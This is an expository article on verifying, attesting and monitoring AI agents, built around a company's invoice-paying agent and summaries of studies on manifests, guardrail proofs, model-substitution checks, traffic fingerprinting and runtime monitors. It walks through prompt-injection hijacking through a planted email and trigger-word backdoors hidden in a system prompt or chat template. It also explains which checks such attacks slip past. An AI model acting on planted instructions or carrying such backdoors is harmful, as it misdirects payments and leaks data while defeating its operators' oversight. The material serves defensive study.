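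The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page showed in September 2026 that the group had adopted the document on goals and use cases, but both designs were still individual proposals.

Neither design fully handles load balancers that terminate the agent's TLS connection, because the evidence is then tied to the connection with the load balancer. If the evidence also contains a hash of the agent's request-signing key, the payment program can link each signed order to the attested machine without relying on the TLS connection.

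### What the bank has to assume

All this evidence depends first on the chip maker. The maker puts the attestation key in the chip, or certifies a key that the chip has generated, and vouches for the hardware that protects it. A dishonest maker, or a thief in its factory, could create keys that sign false evidence the verifier would accept. The bank can't rule this out by inspecting the chip, so it has to trust the maker, though it may reasonably trust a large manufacturer more than an unknown supplier's rented server.

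The hardware must also withstand attack. Physical attacks have undermined some trusted execution environments, which matters on rented machines because the cloud provider physically possesses the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may choose to trust only particular devices in a secure location instead of every device from a manufacturer. A bank could require its customers' agents to run in data centres it considers secure, but it would then be relying on the operators of those data centres, and the hardware was supposed to reduce the need to trust them.

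The reference values must also be right. If the company supplies the approved hash for its own agent, a match shows the bank that the agent is the one the company intended to run. This is valuable against intruders but doesn't protect the bank from a dishonest or careless company. An intruder who can change the reference values can get a malicious version approved, so the verifier needs to know who may update them.

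Finally, a hash identifies a program but does not show what it does. For the bank to rely on the joining program's payment limit, someone it trusts must have read the source code and confirmed that it enforces the limit and produces the approved image. Voit and colleagues expect verifiers to publish the kinds of evaluation they perform, but their draft does not cover proof of how a verifier reached a particular claim, so the bank may be relying on a review it has never seen.

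A small program is easier to review this way. The company could move the payment limit and the list of approved accounts out of the joining program and into a separate payment proxy of a few hundred lines, which would run in its own trusted execution environment. An auditor could read all of its code, and the bank could refuse any order that lacked the proxy's signature. Nobody can review a language model this way, because its weights don't show in any readable form how it will respond to the next invoice.

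## When a changed agent is still the same agent

Suppose the bank approved the invoice agent in March. By November, the firm that hosts the model has replaced it without telling anyone, an accountant has edited one line of the instructions, and the company has added a currency conversion tool. The agent's memory has grown by thousands of notes, and the company now runs two copies. Payment requests still arrive under the same name. Whether they come from the agent the bank approved depends on what the bank wanted to know when it gave its approval.

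*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines an agent's identity as the attributes that stay the same, or nearly the same, over a chosen period. The definition doesn't specify which attributes or what period, so an agent can count as unchanged over a day but not over a year.

### Five candidates

The table shows how the changes since March affect five candidates for the fixed part. A running session is one run of the agent from start to stop. The accountable owner is the person or organisation responsible for what the agent does.

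| Change | Key | Image digest | Agent manifest | Running session | Accountable owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hosting firm replaces the model | Same | Same | Same, if the model keeps its name | Same | Same |
| An accountant edits one instruction | Same | Same, unless the instructions are in the image | Different | Same, unless the agent restarts | Same |
| The company adds a tool | Same | Same, if the tool runs on another server | Different | Same, unless the agent restarts | Same |
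| The memory grows | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| A second copy starts | Same, if the copies share a key | Same | Same | Different | Same |

The key stays the same through all five changes, but SPIRE gives the agent a new key pair at every renewal, even when nothing else has changed. If the key were the agent, the company would have a new agent every half hour. The session has a similar problem, because the invoice agent starts a new session each morning.

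The owner is a stable identifier but doesn't identify the software. Ownership matters most after something has gone wrong, because an agent has no legal personhood and, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, any standing it has comes from a person or organisation. If the company sold the invoice agent to another firm, with its image, instructions and memory, every hash would still match, but the bank would be dealing with a new customer.

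The bank therefore needs the owner's identity to know whom to hold responsible, the manifest to know what it approved, and a separate key for each running copy to know which copy sent a payment.

### What may change without a new approval

Researchers disagree about which parts are essential. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, have in mind people who keep one assistant for years. They count three parts as the lasting agent: its identity record *I*, its memory *M*, and its "body" *B*, which includes the code, instructions, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the host machine are replaceable. If *v* stands for the version of a part, moving the agent to a new model or machine must satisfy three conditions:

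*v*(*I*) after = *v*(*I*) before

*v*(*B*) after = *v*(*B*) before

*v*(*M*) before ≤ *v*(*M*) after

The sign ≤ means that the new memory is a traceable continuation of the old one. On this account, the invoice agent with a new model is the same agent. The edited instruction and the new tool produce a new version of the agent, provided an authorized person approved them.

Zhao and Zhao tested this on an existing agent. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, replaced Codex with Claude Code, a rival coding agent with a different model, and switched its chat service. The hashes of its identity record and memory stayed the same, and all 22 of its past task identifiers survived. This shows that the agent's records can outlast its model. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that they did not test whether the agent still behaved the same way.

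*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. It requires a new approval for any change to the model, tools or permissions, because these determine what actions an agent can take. Memory and conversation may change freely, because they determine only which of those actions it takes.

The two accounts serve different parties. A user wants an assistant that remembers past work, whatever model it runs on, while a bank wants to know whether its approval still covers the software requesting payment. Zhou's line works better for the bank, but it gives too little weight to memory. A note planted in the agent's memory with a new bank account for supplier 118 could misdirect payments for months without any change to the model or tools.

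A company can make its agent's memory traceable by including in each saved version a hash of the previous one. This would reveal whether someone had deleted or rewritten an old note, but not whether someone had planted a false new one, because the version containing it would still include the correct hash.

When an agent is copied, nothing in its files shows which copy is the original. Zhao and Zhao add a number that rises each time the right to act passes from one machine to another, and cooperating systems reject requests that carry an old number. A stolen copy with working credentials can ignore the scheme. To stop it, the service it contacts, such as a bank, would have to check the number, or someone would have to cancel the credentials.

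In practice, the company can keep the agent's name through all these changes and give each approved manifest a version number. The bank would attach its permissions to the version. (The section on keeping a trust decision current covers how permissions should follow a change.)

### What an agent manifest covers

A manifest is useful only if it lists the parts that matter. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built manifests with a separate hash for each of six components: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the document search, the supporting software, and the code that edits the model's output. They changed one component at a time and compared the hashes. Because the hashes are separate, a mismatch shows which component changed.

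Su and colleagues first tested the method on changes that should be hard for it. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, changed a third of the outputs, but the manifest still matched because it did not include the temperature. A harmless rewording of the system prompt left every decision the same but failed the check. The researchers conclude that "detection equals coverage", and that a mismatch is a reason for someone to review the change, not evidence of harm.

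Su and colleagues ran 7,560 examples and found that neither of two judges could reliably tell from an agent's outputs that it had been altered, which suggests that a company can't replace hashes with tests of what the agent does. Simple scoring rules accepted 88.6% of the outputs from altered agents and 97.6% of those from unaltered agents. GPT-5-nano, a language model acting as judge, accepted 94.1% and 99.7% respectively. Its higher acceptance rate for altered agents is less striking given that it also accepted slightly more outputs from unaltered ones.

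There is a mathematical reason for this. Let ε be the average difference between the output probabilities of the approved agent and the altered one over the test inputs. (The measure is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that never overlap.) After *N* test outputs,

P(alarm | altered) − P(alarm | approved) ≤ *N*ε

If the altered agent behaves identically on all the test inputs, ε is 0 and no number of tests will detect the change. Su and colleagues built such an agent by adding a hidden instruction that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. Its decisions matched the original's on every ordinary task, but 81% of its outputs were harmful on 58 inputs with the trigger. The manifest detected the change with one comparison because the system prompt's hash was different.

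They then moved the hidden instruction to the chat template, the file that arranges messages into the format the model expects. Their manifest did not include that file, so the altered agent passed both the output tests and the hash comparison. When the trigger appeared, 86% of its outputs were harmful. For the invoice agent, the manifest should include the chat template, the temperature and the full text of every tool description. The joining program can hash each description when the tool server sends it and refuse any that doesn't match the manifest.

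### Binding a certificate to a set of tools

A manifest in the company's files doesn't help the bank. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the tool list into the agent's certificate, so that an agent with new tools can no longer use its old certificate. Each tool has an identifier, a version, a hash *h* of its code and a set of permissions. The issuer writes the list in a standard form and computes

*H*(certificate) = SHA-256(list of approved tools)

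When the agent requests access, the verifier computes the same hash for the tools the agent has now and grants access only if the two hashes match. If the company adds the currency converter, the hashes differ, and an authorised person or organisation has to approve a new certificate. A new memory does not change the hash. Zhou measured verification at about 97 microseconds. A more private version, which lets an agent prove that its tools are approved without listing them, takes 13.8 milliseconds.

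This closes a gap, because an ordinary certificate stays valid no matter how many tools an agent acquires. But the agent's side supplies the current list, so the verifier can't rely on it unless a trusted execution environment (TEE) or something similar protects the measurement.

When a tool's code is secret, Zhou hashes only its public description, which gives the name, version and request format. The operator of a supplier lookup service could change its code to return false bank details without changing the hash.

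The proposal also works better for narrow tools than for general ones. The invoice agent can read messages, look up suppliers and submit payments, so its tool list is a fair summary of what it can do. A coding agent may have a single tool that runs any program. Its tool list might never change, but the bank would learn almost nothing from it.

### The ATI study

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) provides the most direct measurements of what such checks stop. ATI has five layers. The identity layer checks that the request carries a valid signature, and the trust layer checks the certificate and its issuer. The attestation layer compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved ones. The policy layer checks every database read and write by the agent. The accountability layer keeps a signed log, in which each entry includes a hash of the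 previous one, but doesn't block anything.

Nguyen and Husain simulated a group of universities in which each office had an agent. They wrote 14 attacks, each in five wordings, and ran every wording three times on each of five language models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This gave 75 trials per attack, or slightly fewer where software errors ruined some. They added the layers one at a time. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack failed.

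| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks | Layer meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| Agent told to leak another office's data | 44% | 67% | None |
| Staff member requests a bulk export | 96% | 81% | Policy, in part |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| Old transaction submitted again | 15% | 75% | Policy |
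| Instructions hidden in data | 51% | 52% | None |
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Tampered tool | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| Outside organisation orders a change to records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 100% | Trust |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31% | 32% | None, but the log flags it |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Trust |
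| Certificate from another organisation's issuer | 75% | 100% | Trust |
| Edited instructions | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Average | 43% | 84% | |

When Nguyen and Husain added attestation to the identity and trust layers, the share of attacks stopped rose from 0% to 100% for a swapped model, from 81% to 100% for a tampered tool, and from 27% to 100% for edited instructions. Those two layers had missed these attacks because the key and certificate were still valid.

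Without checks, the least successful attacks failed because the models refused to go along with them. A model may notice that a tool is returning suspicious instructions, but a swapped model does the job, so its behaviour did not reveal the swap. Refusals also varied widely between models. Two of the five never stopped the attack that hid instructions in data, while another stopped it 93% of the time.

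The checks added little overhead. Ordinary tasks succeeded 91% of the time without ATI and 92% with it, and the checks took about 174 microseconds in total for a request with one tool call.

The averages depend on which attacks were chosen, so they don't predict what share of real attacks ATI would stop. For the last three attacks (the two faulty certificates and the edited instructions), Nguyen and Husain measured only the starting point and the deciding layer, and inferred the rest. On the other 11, the average rose from 40% to 80%. Results for attacks that no layer targeted also varied by 10 to 25 points between runs, which gives an idea of the noise.

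The attestation results test whether the program works more than whether it is secure. Everything ran in one process on one machine, and the check compared the current model, tools and prompt with stored values, so it was bound to detect any difference in those values. It identified the tool by its module and function names, so code edited without changing those names would probably have passed. Nothing measured the container or the host, and an intruder who controlled the host could have reported false values.

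The check also ran only once, when a request entered the group of organisations. Agents that the request reached later were not checked, so a change made after entry could have gone unnoticed. The simulation checked the agent that received the request, whereas a bank would want to check the one that sent it. Nguyen and Husain released software that can check the sender, but their results do not come from it.

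Five language models judged whether each attack had been stopped, and four of them were also among the models under test. They agreed on 96% of votes, so a few odd verdicts are unimportant, but they could still share a mistake. That risk matters little for the swapped model, where the program either blocked the request or didn't, but more for attacks such as the leaked data, where a judge has to read the transcript and decide.

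### What Proof-of-Guardrail attests

ATI tries to keep the whole configuration fixed. Another approach fixes only one small part and lets the rest vary. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a guardrail, a program that examines an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. A developer may claim to use a guardrail but skip it to save money, and the agent's users cannot tell.

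The developer puts an open-source wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, in a TEE. The hardware measures the wrapper when it starts. The wrapper then loads the developer's agent, which stays secret and unmeasured. For an input *x* and a response *r*, the TEE signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement *m* and the hash *d* = H(*x*, *r*). A user computes *m* from the published code and *d* from the conversation, then compares them with the document. If both match, this guardrail ran when the agent produced this response.

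Jin and colleagues tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time. Running in the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small one that would have been enough without the TEE, though the difference was less than 20 cents an hour.

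They warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail and design an agent that gets around it. And if the wrapper has a flaw, the unmeasured agent inside the same TEE might bypass the guardrail.

Another gap in their test setup is that the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through an outside company's API. The signed document therefore showed that the wrapper had requested a verdict, but not which model produced it.

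Even so, this approach suits the invoice agent because a payment limit is much easier to enforce correctly than a rule against unsafe content. If the wrapper contained the limit and held the only key that the bank accepted, the company could change the agent's model or instructions without invalidating the proof that the limit applied.

### Checking a model on someone else's machines

Only the hosting firm has the weights of the invoice agent's model, so the firm could save money by running a smaller or less precise version under the same name. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that a customer who pays for a model with 70 billion parameters can't tell from the answers that a model with 7 billion wrote them, if the smaller model handles those questions well.

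Customers can do one check on their own, which is to send the same prompts many times and test statistically whether the answers have the same distribution as the genuine model's. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a test with ten samples per prompt had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real change about three times in four. But the test requires answers from the genuine weights. If these are secret, customers can only compare the service with its own past answers, which may reveal an unannounced update but can't show that the model was originally the advertised one.

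The other methods need the hosting firm's help. Of these, a TEE that covers both the graphics processors and the main processor slows the model least. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that using one reduced the number of answers per second by 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for a confidential computing company, but their lower figure is not far from the earlier result. The customer still has to trust the chip maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that the method ties the firm to particular processors and doesn't extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

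In replay, an auditor reruns the model on a recorded input and compares the answers. Honest runs can differ slightly because computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that this order varies between processors and sometimes between runs on the same processor. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences while still detecting a substitute model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that does this reliably with 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A variant that also compares the model's internal values can detect small changes from as little as one token.

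Zhou calculates how much replay proves. If *n* randomly chosen answers all pass, then with confidence 1 − α the share of answers that would fail is at most

ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

At 99% confidence, up to about 9% of answers could still be wrong after 50 passed checks, and up to 2.3% after 200. A dishonest firm could stay within that 2.3% by giving wrong answers only to the few requests that matter most, such as very large payments. Replay would also work much better for some agents than for others. In Zhou's tests of nine models, the average match between two runs ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The auditor also needs the model's weights, which a firm with a secret model won't give to its customers.

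Cryptographic proof avoids this. The firm publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. Proofs are fast to check but slow to produce. *From Models to Services* reports up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Zhou puts another system at about two minutes per interaction. Song also objects that these systems prove the output of a simplified model that uses whole numbers, while the firm serves one that uses floating-point numbers. An honest firm's real answer might therefore differ from the one it can prove.

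Song's system proves only a random sample of the computation and checks the numbers the firm actually used, within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong and the system checks *k* random pieces, it detects the fault with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^*k*. When half the computation is wrong, 20 checks miss it about once in a million attempts. Song uses 315 checks because a dishonest firm could keep trying until a proof passed.

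Under the default settings, a firm can get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. The check should still catch a firm that sends a request to a cheaper model, since that makes nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computing. In one test, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, so the method is far too slow to check every step of an agent that uses a large model.

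| Method | Reported cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing distributions of answers | About ten samples per prompt | Misses some changes; needs answers from the genuine model |
| TEE | 1% to 8% fewer answers per second, if well configured | The customer must trust the chip maker |
| Replay | A second run of each checked answer | The auditor needs the weights |
| Full cryptographic proof | Minutes per answer | Proves a simplified version of the model |
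| Sampled cryptographic proof | 450 seconds for a very small model | Tolerates errors below a set limit |

A TEE is the only one of these that could cover all the company's payments today without a large loss of speed, but the hosting firm has to offer it. If it doesn't, the company can ask for a fixed model version in its contract and use statistical tests to look for unannounced changes.

### Same measurements, different behaviour

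Suppose the company has all of this: a complete manifest, a certificate tied to the tools and a verified model. It is tempting to conclude that an agent with the same measurements will behave as it did when the bank approved it. The agent's next action *a* depends on more than the measured parts:

*a* = *F*(*W*, *P*, *T*, *S*, *x*, *r*)

Here *W* is the model's weights, *P* the instructions, *T* the tools, *S* the memory, *x* the new input and *r* the random numbers used to choose words. Matching measurements show that *W*, *P* and *T* are unchanged. The conclusion would follow only if *S*, *x* and *r* also stayed the same or made no difference.

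The agent's inputs differ every day because its job is to read new invoices, and one of them may contain a planted instruction. Its memory contains whatever it noted on earlier days. Even when everything else is the same, the action can differ, because a model assigns a probability to each possible next word and the software usually draws one at random. Sokolov acknowledges that an attested record of an agent's action therefore can't show that the model could have produced only that outcome from that input.

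A different measurement doesn't imply different behaviour either. The reworded prompt in Su and colleagues' experiment had a different hash but led to the same decisions.

Supporters of measurement can reply that matching hashes are meant to rule out substitution, not to predict actions. This is useful because a substitution often doesn't show in an agent's behaviour. The swapped model in the ATI study went unnoticed in every trial without attestation, and the agent with the hidden trigger passed every ordinary test.

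This reply seems right, and excluding substitution can also keep earlier test results useful. Suppose the company tested the agent on 1,000 invoices in March and it paid two of them wrongly. If the manifest still matches in November, the company is running the same software it tested, and the error rate is still informative as long as the invoices and the agent's memory haven't changed much in character. If the model has changed, the company has to run the test again.

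The March test provides little evidence of how the agent would handle an invoice written to deceive it, because the test included no such invoices. Confirming that no part of the agent has been replaced doesn't help against hijacking either, because hijacking replaces nothing.

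## Network behaviour as evidence

Hijacking an agent doesn't replace any of its parts, so the company has to look for it in what the agent does. Much of this activity passes over a network. The invoice agent collects mail from one server and sends text to the model's host and payment orders to the bank. The company can record all these connections without changing the agent.

Security teams use such records in three ways. Fingerprinting compares traffic with samples from known agents to identify which agent produced it. Anomaly detection compares an agent's traffic with its own past traffic. Teams can also check traffic against behavioural constraints, which are limits set in advance, such as a list of permitted addresses. A hijacked invoice agent would usually pass a fingerprint check, because the same software is still producing the traffic, but it might well contact an address that isn't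 on the list.

### How a hijacked agent passes the other checks

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) contrast hijacked agents with two kinds of agent that are easier to handle. Authentication keeps out an agent that has no valid credentials, and authorization restricts an agent that asks for more than its owner allowed. A hijacked agent already has its owner's credentials and permissions, so it doesn't need to break in or gain new rights.

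Suppose the invoice agent can open web links, and a supplier's email contains a line telling it to upload the company's supplier list to an outside address. The attack would go like this:

1. The joining program fetches the email and adds its text to the context. This is the approved program, so the image digest matches.
2. The model treats the planted line as an instruction, because instructions and data reach it as one stream of text. The model and the system prompt match the agent manifest.
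3. The model outputs a request to upload the list, and the joining program carries it out like any other tool call.
4. If the agent signs the request, the signature is valid, because the agent did send it.
5. If a verifier asks for fresh evidence, the hardware signs the same measurements as the day before.

In the ATI study, the full set of checks made almost no difference to attacks of this kind. The only new behaviour in this example is a connection to an unfamiliar address. If the email had asked for a payment to a different account, even that sign would be missing, because the order would go to the usual bank.

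### What an observer can see

TLS encrypts the content of a connection but leaves several features visible:

| Feature | What it shows | For the invoice agent | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations | The network addresses a machine contacts | The mail server, the model's host and the bank | Unrelated services can share an address at a cloud provider |
| Name lookups | The domain names a machine looks up to find those addresses | api.bank.example | A program can encrypt its lookups or connect without one |
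| Volume | The number of bytes in each direction | A few kilobytes for each payment order | A long invoice can look like a theft of data |
| Timing | The gaps between packets and between requests | Short bursts, with pauses while the model answers | A busy server changes the gaps |
| Connection settings | The encryption methods and options a program offers when it connects | The settings of the joining program's TLS library | Many programs use the same library |

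Two common formats, JA3 and JA4, condense a program's TLS settings into a short string that analysts can look up. JA4 sorts some of those settings first, because certain browsers shuffle them on every connection.

A monitor on the machine can also detect which program is responsible for network traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, describes a Windows tool that logs each name lookup together with the program that made it. A company could then raise an alarm whenever a program looks up a language model's address and then starts a command shell. The study notes that a monitor on an employee's computer can't detect agents inside virtual machines or containers, or agents that run entirely in the cloud. For the invoice agent, the company would need a monitor on the rented server.

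### Recognising an agent by its traffic

Agents leave recognisable traffic because they work in steps. A web search followed by a summary produces two bursts of packets separated by a pause, while an agent that generates images sends a little text, waits and then sends a large file.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested how well such patterns identify an agent. They chose 50 popular custom versions of ChatGPT and had a program use each one through a web browser, which produced 7,311 recordings of encrypted traffic. They divided each recording into 1,800 time windows, counted the packets and bytes in each direction, and trained a neural network on the counts. Their system, AgentPrint, reached an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of an agent's recordings that the system finds with the share of its identifications that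 are right, and a perfect score is 1. The score was 0.848 when the test also included agents from outside the 50. Random guessing among 50 agents would be right about 2% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested under favourable conditions. They wrote prompts to trigger each agent's special functions, discarded short text-only conversations, and assumed that a user talks to one agent at a time. Agents that mostly produced plain text were often confused with one another.

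AgentPrint uses the traffic between a user and an agent, but the invoice agent mostly exchanges data with its model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of traffic in 2,838 runs by teams of two to five agents. A classifier given only packet sizes, timing and direction correctly identified the type of task, out of ten types such as coding and contract analysis, about 85% of the time. With only one agent's traffic, it was right 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

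These agents all used one small model on the researchers' own server, so there were no internet delays. The classifier also only had to choose among tasks it had seen in training. Its accuracy depended on how the agents worked together. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on teams with a central planner and tested it on teams without one, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A company that reorganised its agents would have to collect new samples.

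In the same study, a classifier distinguished ten models by their traffic with 97.7% accuracy, so a company might notice without a hosting firm's help that the firm had secretly replaced a model. However, the traffic fingerprint depends on the whole serving system, including its hardware and software, so a faster server might look like a new model. Rewording the prompts also reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5% in one test. A changed fingerprint would be a reason to run the statistical tests described earlier, but not proof of a substitution.

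Websites can measure more than an observer on the network can. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), six web agents each visited a test site 30 times. The site recorded request timing, connection settings, and mouse and keyboard activity. A simple classifier distinguished the agents from one another, from people and from older web crawlers with 100% accuracy. One agent, Browser Use, was easy to spot because 89% of its requests had combinations of headers that no real browser would send.

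The perfect score applies to six agents following the same instructions on one site. After three requests, the F1 score was just above 0.6. Kang and colleagues also warn that timing may change with the task. The order in which agents listed their encryption methods probably depended on whether the host's processor had built-in support for a particular method, so moving an agent to another server could change its fingerprint.

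A thief's copy of the invoice agent uses the same libraries and works in the same steps, so a fingerprint can identify a kind of agent but not whose it is. An attacker with different software can also imitate a fingerprint, and Kang and colleagues mention a public library that can copy any program's TLS settings. A bank therefore shouldn't grant access based on a fingerprint. Fingerprints are more useful for finding agents missing from the company's registry, or for noticing that requests under the invoice agent's name have started coming from a different program.

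### Departures from an agent's past

Anomaly detection starts with a record of normal behaviour, called a baseline. A simple version measures how far today's value *x* is from the average μ, in units of the standard deviation σ, which is the usual size of the variation:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Suppose the invoice agent averages 300 payments a morning, with a standard deviation of 20, and the company raises an alarm when *z* is above 3. On the last morning of the month the agent makes 380 payments, so *z* is 4 and the alarm goes off although nothing is wrong. If a planted email makes the agent send one extra payment to a thief on an otherwise average morning, *z* is 0.05 and there is no alarm.

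Real detectors combine many features, but many attacks on agents hardly change any that are visible from outside. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained classifiers on 605 normal agent sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had tampered with what the agent sent to its tools or received from them. It measured the probability that a classifier gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With only tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments, the probability was 0.64. It rose to 0.917 when the same type of classifier could use the text of the calls and responses, and the best classifier reached 0.975. The attacks mostly changed the content of the calls rather than which tools the agent used.

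The company can read the tool calls because it runs the joining program. An outsider on the network would not see even the tool names, although packet timing, which Zavrak did not use, might help a little.

The high scores need some discounting. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones from eight, so the classifiers may partly have recognised that model's style. On a second set of sessions, with subtler attacks, the best score was 0.784. Zavrak found that testing on the same tasks used in training raised the score without content from 0.640 to 0.898, because the classifier had learned which tools went with which task. When a vendor quotes a detection rate, companies should ask whether the test used the same tasks as the training.

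Standard network sensors are unlikely to provide useful evidence about AI agents. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) found that two common tools raised no meaningful alerts on simulated MCP traffic, though they also missed simulated malware in the same test.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million actions a day, of which ten are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones. On an average day:

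True alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

False alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

P(hostile | alarm) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the company needs about 84 hours of work a day to find ten hostile actions. Improving the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about ordinary computer networks and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems.

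A company can improve these numbers by judging whole sessions instead of single actions. If the million actions belong to 10,000 sessions and the ten hostile ones all occur in one of them, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per session gives only ten false alarms a day. But a long session has more chances to look abnormal, which makes that rate harder to achieve. Zavrak's best classifier by this measure flagged 7.1% of normal sessions, which would mean about 710 false alarms a day.

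### Limits stated in advance

Behavioural constraints don't require a baseline. For the invoice agent, the company might write:

- It may connect only to the mail server, the model's host and the bank.
- It may read files only in the invoice folder.
- It may send at most 10 megabytes a day to the model's host.
- It may not start any program except the joining program.

A connection to any address outside the permitted set is a violation, so the company doesn't have to estimate how unusual the connection is. Disguising the planted instruction doesn't change which addresses are permitted, so in the example above, uploading the supplier list would break the rule however the email was worded.

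Some limits concern the order of actions. For example, the invoice agent might be allowed to submit a payment only after looking up the supplier's account in the approved list. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that enforces such rules on an agent's tool calls. The system uses a reference monitor, a trusted component that every call must pass through and that can stop a call before it takes effect. A monitor that only records traffic can detect a violation only after it has happened.

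Someone has to write the limits, and they can easily be so tight that they block legitimate work or so loose that they let attacks through. Li and colleagues let users write the limits themselves, start from a template, or have a language model draft them from a description of the task. They say that a person should still review the result where security matters most. A drafted limit may easily be too loose, because a task description rarely mentions what the task doesn't need.

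### The AEGIS experiment

Li and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind, called AEGIS, for large computers that many research groups share to run jobs. AEGIS monitors more than the network, because a connection to a permitted address can look innocent unless the monitor also tracks which file the agent has just read.

AEGIS works in five steps:

1. The operator signs a profile of limits and ties it to one job, so that an attacker can't substitute a looser profile.
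2. A collector on each machine uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to record when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, makes a connection, sends data or starts a program.
3. Every second, the collector signs a report with the list of accesses, the byte counts and a hash of the agent's process state.
4. A central verifier compares the report with the profile. It also looks across agents, and raises an alarm if one agent writes a file that another reads soon afterwards without permission to share data.
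5. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows, isolates, suspends or ends the job.

The researchers ran four attacks on a 256-core server, three times each. AEGIS detected all of them in all 12 trials.

| Attack | How the instructions reach the agent | What gives it away | Data sent before detection (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | A file in shared storage | A forbidden file and an unapproved address | 68 bytes |
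| Shared machine | Text left in a temporary folder by another user's job | An unapproved address | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | Hidden instructions in the tool's output | A sensitive file and a forbidden transfer | 519 bytes |
| Cooperating agents | Several hijacked agents, one of which leaves data for another to send | Forbidden files and the link between the agents | 503 bytes |

The median delay was about 500 milliseconds for every attack, mostly because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With reports every 100 milliseconds the delay was 50 milliseconds, and with reports every ten seconds it was five seconds. In real use, an attack could begin at any point in the one-second interval, so the wait for the next report would range from almost nothing to a full second.

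The amounts of stolen data were also small because of how the researchers wrote the attacks. At one gigabit per second, an agent could send about 60 megabytes in half a second, enough for a very long list of suppliers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS limits the damage from an attack but does not prevent its first step.

The central verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time, but collecting the data added more overhead. In tests that only repeated one operation, monitoring made opening files 24.0% slower, reading them 28.3% slower and making network connections 4.0% slower. Ordinary programs spend most of their time on other things, so these figures are upper bounds. In simulations of mixed work, the slowdown stayed below 5% in 14 of 16 configurations.

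Li and colleagues also replayed the four attacks against other defences:

| Defence | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| AEGIS | 4 of 4 |
| Searching outgoing traffic for sensitive data | 2 of 4 |
| Auditing file access | 2 of 4 |
| Strict sandboxing | 2 of 4 |
| Anomaly detection for each agent separately | 0 of 4 |

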